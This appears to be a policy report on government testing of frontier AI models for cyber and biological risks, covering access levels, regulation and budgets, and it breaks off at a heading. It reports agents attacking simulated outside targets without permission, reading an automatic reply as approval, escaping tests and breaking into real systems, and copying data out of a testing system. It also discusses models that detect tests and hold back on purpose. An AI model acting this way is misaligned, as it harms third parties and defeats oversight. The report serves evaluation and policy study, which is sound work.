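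UK AISI measured the 29.2% attack rate on a pre-release version of Astra, with the classifiers that detect cyber misuse turned off, so it should not be read as the share of customers' jobs in which Astra will attack somebody. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but no published figure shows how often they would have blocked these particular attacks, so an official cannot simply scale the 29.2% down.

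The instructions also affected how often Astra attacked outside targets. After UK AISI rewrote them to say that only certain local systems were in scope, it completed such attacks only occasionally. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. In a product where a person answers these requests, that person could refuse, but they would not have had the chance with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never asked.

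UK AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. If Astra noticed that its surroundings were fake, it could have been more careful because it suspected a test, or less careful because it thought nobody could get hurt.

The test conditions probably most resemble those inside AI companies and testing bodies, where staff run models without the public filters. The simulation is therefore more useful for deciding how to contain Astra during testing than for estimating the risk from the filtered version that customers use.

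UK AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. The Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's agents sometimes break into real systems. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that another OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

OpenAI responded to GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy results partly by saying that the public version has stricter safeguards than the tested one and that customers need an extra security review for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. This is a fair point about the risk from ordinary customers, but it needs separate evidence. UK AISI could provide some by repeating the test on the public version with its safeguards on.

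### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Biology benchmarks have a similar gap. A model may answer difficult questions about viruses, but a novice still has to understand the answers and carry out the steps by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured how much models helped novices in practice.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

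The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. Chance could easily explain this difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Few people finished the core tasks, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

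The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, almost three times the share that did. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Officials should therefore not conclude from the lack of a significant difference that there was no uplift.

The participants' habits may help explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to successful experiments. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one core task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

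For mid-2025 models, the trial is good evidence against a very large average benefit to novices under these conditions. It did not test experts, people with much more practice at using AI, or agents connected to laboratory equipment. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Later models may make fewer of the errors that held people back, so Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. To learn whether the benefit has grown, officials would need to repeat the trial with newer models and with either more people or easier tasks.

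The British government was more confident in its December 2025 press release, saying that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both findings could be right, because a model may help with particular procedures without enabling many people to complete a long sequence of them.

### Estimating probabilities with experts

Trials like this are slow and impossible to run for most attacks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) instead asked cybersecurity experts to estimate probabilities from benchmark results.

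In their scenario, a criminal gang tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts considered only the malware step. Forecasters in a separate study had put the gang's chance of success at this step without AI at 25%. The experts looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. They discussed their answers in two groups and then revised them.

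The experts put the gang's chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. These figures come from only five experts. Seven finished, but Murray and colleagues dropped two who had misunderstood the question.

The groups also disagreed about what the puzzles show. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55–60% in one group and 33% in the other. One group thought a model able to solve such puzzles would greatly help gangs with limited technical skills. The other thought real malware involves many connected problems that a puzzle leaves out, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. This disagreement was larger than the uplift the experts attributed to the models of the time. More puzzles would not resolve it, but a study of people attempting the real work in a safe setting might.

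The experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how skilled the gang was at using AI and how much time it had. These are mostly deployment conditions, and the scenario had not specified them. It deliberately excluded safeguards by assuming the gang already had access to the model's full abilities.

An official can put the safeguards back into the estimate. If the gang gets full use of the model with probability $a$, and otherwise does no better than before, its chance of success is

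$$a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0$$

where $p_1$ is its chance with the model and $p_0$ its chance without it. Take $p_0$ as 25% and $p_1$ as 50%. If filters and account checks hold $a$ down to 20%, the gang's chance is 30%. If the weights are public, $a$ is close to 100% and the gang's chance is close to 50%. Red teamers can help estimate $a$, while $p_1$ needs people who know how gangs make malware.

### Threshold tests

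A threshold test gives officials a yes or no instead of a probability. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks on an unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and the others at the firm Nemesys Insights.

Researchers recruited 527 non-experts and asked them to write attack plans for fictional characters. In each of the four fields, some people had only ordinary internet access and others had the model from the start. Another group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. This let the researchers distinguish how much the model helped people create a plan from how much it helped them improve one.

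A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete. Operational experts, with backgrounds such as terrorism research, intelligence or policing, judged whether the attacker could manage the practical steps without getting caught. The team counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and it appeared in both the new and the revised plans.

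Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% to 69% of the model-assisted plans, depending on the field. A model can therefore provide expert-level instruction without making novices' plans much better. After Amazon changed the model's training and its content filter, the team retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

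A test that the developer runs and repeats in this way can guide a release, but a government should examine its thresholds closely. Requiring improvement in both kinds of plan guards against false alarms but can miss real help. In the chemical field, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, but this did not count as material uplift. Each group had only 35 to 49 people per field, so the test could also have missed smaller effects. Amazon was testing its own model, so it would help if independent experts repeated the grading.

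The experts' scores are also predictions, because nobody could ethically carry out the plans. A plan that looks convincing on paper may fail for the practical reasons that stopped most of Hong and colleagues' novices. Officials could use harmless laboratory trials to check whether the plans that experts rate highly are the ones people can follow.

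## How far does access to developers decide what a government can find out?

Amazon's researchers could test an unreleased model, change its training and test it again because the model was their own. Government testers usually have to ask the developer for access. Unless a model's weights are public or the law requires otherwise, the developer decides which version the testers see, how often they can run it and when they have to stop.

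*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts. Model access is what testers can do with the model itself. Model information is what the developer tells them about the model's training data, deployment settings and safeguards, and about the developer's own test results. The time frame is how long testers have. The paper covers private evaluators as well as public institutes.

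A developer can limit one kind of access while being generous with another. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters to attack, along with lists of known weaknesses and details of how the filters work.

### What testers can do with a model

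With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its outputs. They learn much more if the developer gives them a version that was trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones, often called a helpful-only model, and switches off the filters around it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read all of it can often tell whether a model was unable to do a task, refused it or held back. UK AISI knew from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning that the model had suspected an automatic reply. However, written reasoning can leave out what led to an answer, so reasoning that shows no sign of holding back is only weak evidence that the model isn't doing so.

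Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Black-box testers see only the token it picked, but grey-box testers can also see the probabilities, usually as logarithms (log-probabilities). They can therefore notice when a model that gave a safe answer was close to giving a dangerous one.

Charnock and colleagues also count some retraining as grey-box access. Testers supply their own examples, and the developer's system trains a copy of the model on them. This can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and it matters most for models that customers will be able to retrain themselves. A model that becomes good at a task after 50 examples probably had most of the ability already, but if it needs 50,000, the testers may have taught it the task.

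With white-box access, testers can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. They can search for attacks more efficiently by using gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the parameters would alter the output. They can also choose what to reward when they retrain the model. On open-weight models, such methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying them on a closed model.

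### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels AL1 to AL3. The table also lists the errors most likely to remain at each level. One such error is failing to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently when it appears in a prompt.

| Level | What testers get | Questions they can answer | Errors likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
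| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, versions without safeguards, visible reasoning, basic facts about the training data, at least 20 working days | Can the model do the task when somebody prompts it well? Do the safeguards stop obvious attacks? | Missing abilities that prompts do not bring out; missing backdoors; mistaking deliberate underperformance for inability |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, retraining on the testers' own data, the filters' responses, the developer's test methods | How likely is a dangerous answer, even a rare one? Can modest retraining bring out an ability? Which requests get past the filters? | Missing backdoors that show up only in the internals; crediting the model with something the testers taught it |
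| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, the filters themselves, detailed training data, full internal reports, more than 20 working days | Are there signs inside the model that it is holding back? Do the developer's own results stand up? | Misreading internal signals; missing abilities that better tools bring out later |

Two problems can occur at every level of access. The developer may change the model between the test and the release, which is more likely if the test takes a month. Testers may also choose the wrong tasks, which more access would not correct.

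Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. This is partly circular, because someone has to know that a model's ability has jumped before choosing the deeper tests. That information would usually come from the developer's own tests, so outside testers would still depend on the developer to know how closely to look.

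The information developers share can be as limited as the model access they give. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This was somewhat useful, but it didn't show METR how OpenAI had run its tests or how good they were. A full internal report with transcripts, which belongs to AL3, would let testers check both.

Researchers disagree about whether even AL3 would be enough. Rost argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models that detect tests and change their behaviour. Charnock and colleagues are more hopeful, because researchers working on open-weight models have used activations to look for deliberate underperformance. The underlying disagreement is about how reliably anyone can interpret a model's internals. Deeper access should make a low score stronger evidence that a model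 lacks an ability, but nobody knows how much stronger.

### How a small quota hides rare behaviour

Suppose a model attacks a system outside its task in 1% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that testers see this at least once in $n$ runs is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 63% for 100 runs and 95% for 300. Testers need proportionally more runs to catch rarer behaviour.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 0.1% behaviour |
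|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Testers who have a quota of 300 runs and must cover ten kinds of task can give each kind only 30 runs. If a behaviour appears in 1% of runs on just one of those kinds, they have a 26% chance of seeing it. After release, a product that handles a million jobs a day would produce even a behaviour that occurs in only 0.1% of jobs about a thousand times a day.

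A deadline limits the number of runs, just as a quota does. Suppose the developer allows 30 runs a day. In four working days the testers can complete 120 runs, which gives them a 70% chance of seeing the behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. In 20 working days they can complete 600, and the chance is above 99%. Long tasks also use many tokens per run. UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network The Last Ones, so 300 runs would use up to 30 billion.

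Log-probabilities can replace some of these runs. To estimate a 1% probability to within half a percentage point by sampling, testers need about 1,500 answers to the same question. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", they can read the probability from one query. This does not work for a long attack, which a model can carry out in countless ways, so testing agents still takes many runs.

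### Voluntary agreements in the United States and Britain

CAISI has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements since 2024. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these cover testing before and after release, and that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow classified testing and let experts from other agencies take part.

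This is a respectable record for a body that cannot compel anyone. CAISI appears to often get the most important part of AL1, which is the version without safeguards. But the number of evaluations does not show how long each one lasted or how many runs it included. The government's priorities also affect the terms of CAISI's partnerships. According to NIST, CAISI renegotiated earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the White House's plan for AI.

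Voluntary testers may get little time. UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, under a quarter of the 20 working days in AL1. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. Instead, they use standard prompts and public benchmarks, which find obvious problems. The 30-day testing window in US Executive Order 14409 is about as long as AL1's 20 working days.

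A tester that relies on voluntary access can also lose it for reasons unrelated to its work, such as the White House's reported request to hold new models back from British testers.

### The EU's Code of Practice and legal powers

The EU combines a voluntary code with a law. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and evaluators should receive earlier test results and information about training data when the risk and the evaluation method require them. For monitoring after release, companies have to provide the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those models' reasoning.

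The Code leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open. It can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which Charnock and colleagues match to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They admit that others could interpret the Code differently, so a company could argue for giving less access, at least until a regulator or a court settles the meaning. These terms also apply mainly to evaluators working with the company, so they do not by themselves give the EU AI Office access to a model.

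Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the EU's AI Office to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company with inadequate safeguards risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

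The AI Office used its power to demand information within a month of gaining it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions were about security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself.

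In early November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A legal duty to report cannot produce information that the company does not have, so a regulator might learn more by testing the model or inspecting the logs.

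The Commission does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model. In November, Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possible next step, although news reports in October had called the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic an investigation. Starting with questions makes sense because the answers help the AI Office decide what to test. Knowing that the Commission has this power may also encourage companies to answer fully.

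It is less clear whether the EU can test a model before release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says it can. But some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The site quotes a Commission official who says the rules will not be applied during testing unless a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If this reading holds, the EU has the strongest powers of the three but may be unable to use them before release, when British and American testers often do their work.

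### Models that need no permission

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government with enough computing power has white-box access to the model for as long as it wants. It can retrain a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, read its activations and run it as often as its budget allows.

The testers still lack some things that AL3 would provide. A company that publishes weights need not publish its training data or its own test results. Testers also usually have to wait for the release, though the British and American test of Kimi K3 was an exception.

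Governments can therefore end up with the deepest access to models that are not the most capable. This access helps them track how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones and develop new evaluation methods. It is less useful for spotting a new ability, because the first model to have it may well be closed.

### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding security flaws, the company limited access to a selected group of more than 40 organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems. Public bodies got very different access.

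| Public body | Access to Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|
| NSA, the US signals intelligence agency | Using it by 19 April |
| CAISI | Reportedly testing it in April |
| UK AISI | Among the first testers outside the United States; reportedly no access to the later Mythos 5.1 |
| CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency | A briefing from Anthropic, but reportedly no access by 21 April |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An offer in late May; access to Mythos 5 by September, but not to Mythos 5.1 |

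CISA lacked access to Mythos even though it helps protect American power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but CISA could not use a briefing to check Anthropic's claims or look for flaws in its own systems. Turmoil inside CISA may also have slowed its efforts to get the model, though Axios could not establish whether it had.

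The NSA, on the other hand, was using Mythos, Axios reported, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved in February to cut the company off. Axios did not report what the NSA was using the model for. Other organisations mostly used it to scan their own systems, so the NSA's access does not mean that the agency was evaluating it.

Other American agencies did not know whether they were allowed to use Mythos. Some asked the White House budget office, which said it was looking into the matter (Axios, *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). By late August the NSA had a key role in a new voluntary testing programme. The agency wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models,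 top official says*, 2026).

The EU's access depended on the company. tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model without being asked, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no concrete talks about access. The EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber that month. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the American government's permission to share Mythos.

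Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then spent months negotiating what kind of access and how much. diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* mentions that it was also unsettled what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through Mythos. An agency that uses a company's model to examine its own networks may reveal their weaknesses to that company.

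The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos, but later eased the restrictions. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released that version to selected partners. By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed, but ENISA did not get it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the British institute did not get it either.

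The Commission's spokesperson credited the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" rather than the AI Act, even though the Act's enforcement powers had applied for over a month. The access is still useful because ENISA can look for flaws that Mythos 5 would help attackers find, but it came too late to inform any European decision about the model's first release.

### The developers' case

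Developers can have good reasons to limit access. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Leaked notes on how to get past a filter would help attackers. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and white-box access might help someone recover some of its parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

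In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, agents got data out of one of its testing systems, which makes this worry more concrete. Testers who use a closed model remotely never hold its weights, so the incident does not show that UK AISI would lose them. But a developer deciding whether to hand over something more sensitive could reasonably ask what has changed since.

Access also takes up the developer's time. Staff have to set up accounts, prepare special versions of the model, answer questions and supervise the testers, often in the last weeks before a release. A longer test may delay the launch. If several governments each want a month with every model, the burden could be large, especially for a small company.

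Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these problems. Their proposals include:

- running deeper tests through an interface, so that the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers
- letting testers read the most sensitive documents only on the company's premises
- giving testers temporary accounts, access only to what their task requires, and logs of everything they do
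- appointing one person at the company to coordinate the test
- agreeing on standard terms, so that nobody has to negotiate each test from scratch

These precautions are ordinary in other industries, and the paper concludes that AL2 is already feasible. It also argues that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is less convincing, because it shows only that companies find today's limited access worth the trouble, and they may not think the same of deeper access.

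Newer techniques could allow testers and developers to keep secrets from each other. For example, a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the result. Government testers could then use classified questions without showing them to the company. CAISI is working on such techniques with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for using data without exposing it. Charnock and colleagues caution that these techniques must become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them for large models.

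### Dependence and criticism

A public body that needs a company's consent for its next test has a reason to avoid offending that company. Even if everyone acts in good faith, the body might delay an embarrassing result, soften its wording or avoid asking for access that the company is likely to refuse.

UK AISI's record is some evidence against this worry. It published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated outsiders without permission, and OpenAI evidently did not cut off its access, since it later tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. But the public can't see what criticism a body toned down or left out before publishing.

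A legal right to test reduces a government's dependence on developers but doesn't remove it. The EU AI Office can demand documents, but it will still learn more, and sooner, if a company's engineers are willing to explain them. Whether access is legally required or voluntary, it would help to agree on publication terms before a test begins. The government and the company could settle what the company may remove from the report for security reasons, and the testers could state in the report whether the missing parts affect their conclusions. The AI Office was still seeking ideas on this in late November 2026, when it invited experts to discuss the access and publication rights of evaluators embedded in companies.

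### Access without the staff to use it

More access helps only if evaluators have time to use it. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators have to experiment with harnesses and read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether a result is real.

Suppose a developer allows 300 runs, and only an expert reader would recognise the behaviour that worries the testers. If each transcript takes an hour to read, reading them all takes 300 hours, or almost two people working full time for four weeks. One reader with four eight-hour days gets through 32. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that it appears somewhere in the 300 transcripts, but only about a 28% chance that it appears in the 32 the reader opens. Search software could improve the reader's odds.

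Deeper access requires rarer skills. A team can do little with activations unless it has a researcher who can interpret them, and retraining takes machine-learning engineers who can tell whether the training went wrong. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator's staff stays the same size however long the test lasts, so that more days always mean more expert hours. But a public institute that has to test three new models in the same month would have to split its staff between them.

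The EU has started to gather experts to help it use its new powers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. They can help the office decide what to demand and how to judge the answers, but it also needs engineers to run the tests.

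A small team would probably gain most from a version of the model without safeguards, enough runs and a full month for testing, because it already has the skills to use all three. Log-probabilities are the next priority, since they reduce the number of runs needed. White-box access to closed models can wait until the team has people who have used these methods successfully, and staff can practise on open-weight models without a developer's permission.

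## How many people and how much money does the work take?

Britain's testing institute has a budget of roughly $85 million a year, and its American counterpart has $10 million to $15 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that salaries and staff overheads make up most of the cost of such a body. How much testing it can do therefore depends largely on how many people it can hire and keep.

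### Budgets and headcounts

A UK AISI budget of about $85 million fits two press reports that give different figures for CAISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, or just under $90 million.

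CAISI had $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before. The other $5 million was half of a loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for technology projects. Unless CAISI had money left over, it lost a third of its funding when the fiscal year ended on 30 September. That autumn, Britain promised its own institute another £120 million.

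The $10 million for CAISI was a maximum. Congress's instructions for 2026, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allowed "up to" that amount but gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for its AI research.

Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. It has almost six times the money, so it can spend up to twice as much per employee, whether on higher pay, computing or outside research. At IFP's estimated cost per person, $15 million would pay for about 33 people, or five or six for each of CAISI's six teams. According to NIST, CAISI also has 17 tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan, which would mean about two people per task.

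More of the British institute's work is also public. The developers' safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because its staff may have reported flaws that the companies did not credit to them, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

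The EU AI Office is harder to compare with either body because it is also a regulator, so its total budget and headcount would overstate its capacity for testing. A fair comparison would count only the people who can design, run or interpret an evaluation.

### What a testing centre would cost

In 2026, IFP estimated the resources CAISI would need to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. IFP started with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other costs of employing someone. This gives about $350,000 per person.

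To the total for staff, IFP adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. A centre therefore costs $1.10 \times 1.18 \approx 1.30$ times its staff bill, or about $454,000 per person. IFP gives totals of $26 million a year for a "limited" centre and $84 million for an "equipped" one. Working backwards from those totals gives an approximate breakdown:

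| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at $350,000 each | $20.0 million (about 57 people) | $64.7 million (about 185 people) |
| Other overheads | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |

The equipped centre would cost more than the limited one because it would have about 128 more staff, and every other cost is a percentage of the staff bill. The limited centre would run its core tests on new American and foreign models, covering weapons, cyberattacks, hidden backdoors and Chinese propaganda. It would also write basic standards and hold two meetings a year with outsiders. The equipped centre would test more often and more broadly. It would also help the intelligence agencies decide what to collect on foreign AI projects, help run a centre where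 companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks, and take a leading part in international standards.

Much of the larger budget would therefore pay for work other than testing. IFP divides the equipped centre's main work into four parts:

- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field
- $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries
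- $3.5 million for bringing AI experts into government

A government that wanted only a good testing team could leave out much of the last two, and some of the standards work.

Several of the assumptions are uncertain. IFP applies the same salary to everyone, which it says is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Raising the average salary by $50,000 would add about $9 million to the equipped centre's costs, or about $22 million if overheads rose in proportion. The 1.8 multiplier is based on NIST as a whole, and NIST's laboratories may have quite different overheads from an AI team.

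IFP also expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. This looks optimistic. In 2026, two models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy network, which had taken five months to build and was meant to outlast that year's models. If tests become outdated this quickly, the $24.6 million for developing them is a permanent cost and may be too little.

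The 8% for computing is probably the least reliable figure, because it depends on the size of the payroll rather than the amount of testing. A centre that tests 12 models a year on 20 long tasks, with 50 runs of each, would need 12,000 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168, and at that price the year's testing would cost about $2 million. This is more than the limited centre's computing budget and about a third of the equipped centre's. If evaluators allowed ten times as many tokens per run, to find out what a well-funded attacker could do, the bill could rise to $20 million. Free access from developers would reduce the bill but make the testers more dependent on them.

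The $84 million estimate is close to the British budget, but the two figures are not fully independent. IFP checked its staffing figures against UK AISI and other testing organisations, so some agreement was likely. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget. This is little help in planning, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

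### What Congress has offered

American politicians have proposed sums from $20 million to $100 million. None had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | $20 million | Approved in committee in June; no vote in the full House by mid-September |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million | No 2027 spending bill enacted by 30 November |
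| Great American AI Act (draft) | $100 million for 2027–2029 | Sponsors split the draft into separate bills |

The president's request combines $11 million of base funding with $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. The $27 million total would roughly pay for the limited centre. The administration wrote the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so it doesn't reflect the alarm those models caused.

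The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill for the Commerce Department and related agencies by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). But IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that none of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by 30 November. The government was running on a temporary measure that ran until 11 December, and a Republican senator expected another extension until February or March (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Such extensions usually keep agencies at their existing funding, so CAISI would probably stay near $10 million until then. The White House could ask for an exception, but the exceptions Trapnell names are for defence and fighting wildfires. Even if Congress then approved the full $27 million, about half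 the fiscal year would be over before CAISI could start using it to hire.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the right amount is "closer to $100 million". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both reasons may have played a part. The $20 million therefore reflects House procedure rather than an estimate of what the work costs.

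The $100 million also appears in a draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. The House Science Committee passed the ones assigned to it, but they had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that the bills might be combined for a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed before a new Congress takes over in January.

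NIST could also give CAISI more money without new legislation. IFP says about 70% of NIST's main research account, which totals roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible. Moving 2% of the whole account would give CAISI another $22 million, but other NIST programmes would lose that money. The words "up to" in Congress's instructions may also discourage NIST from moving it.

### Hiring and keeping staff

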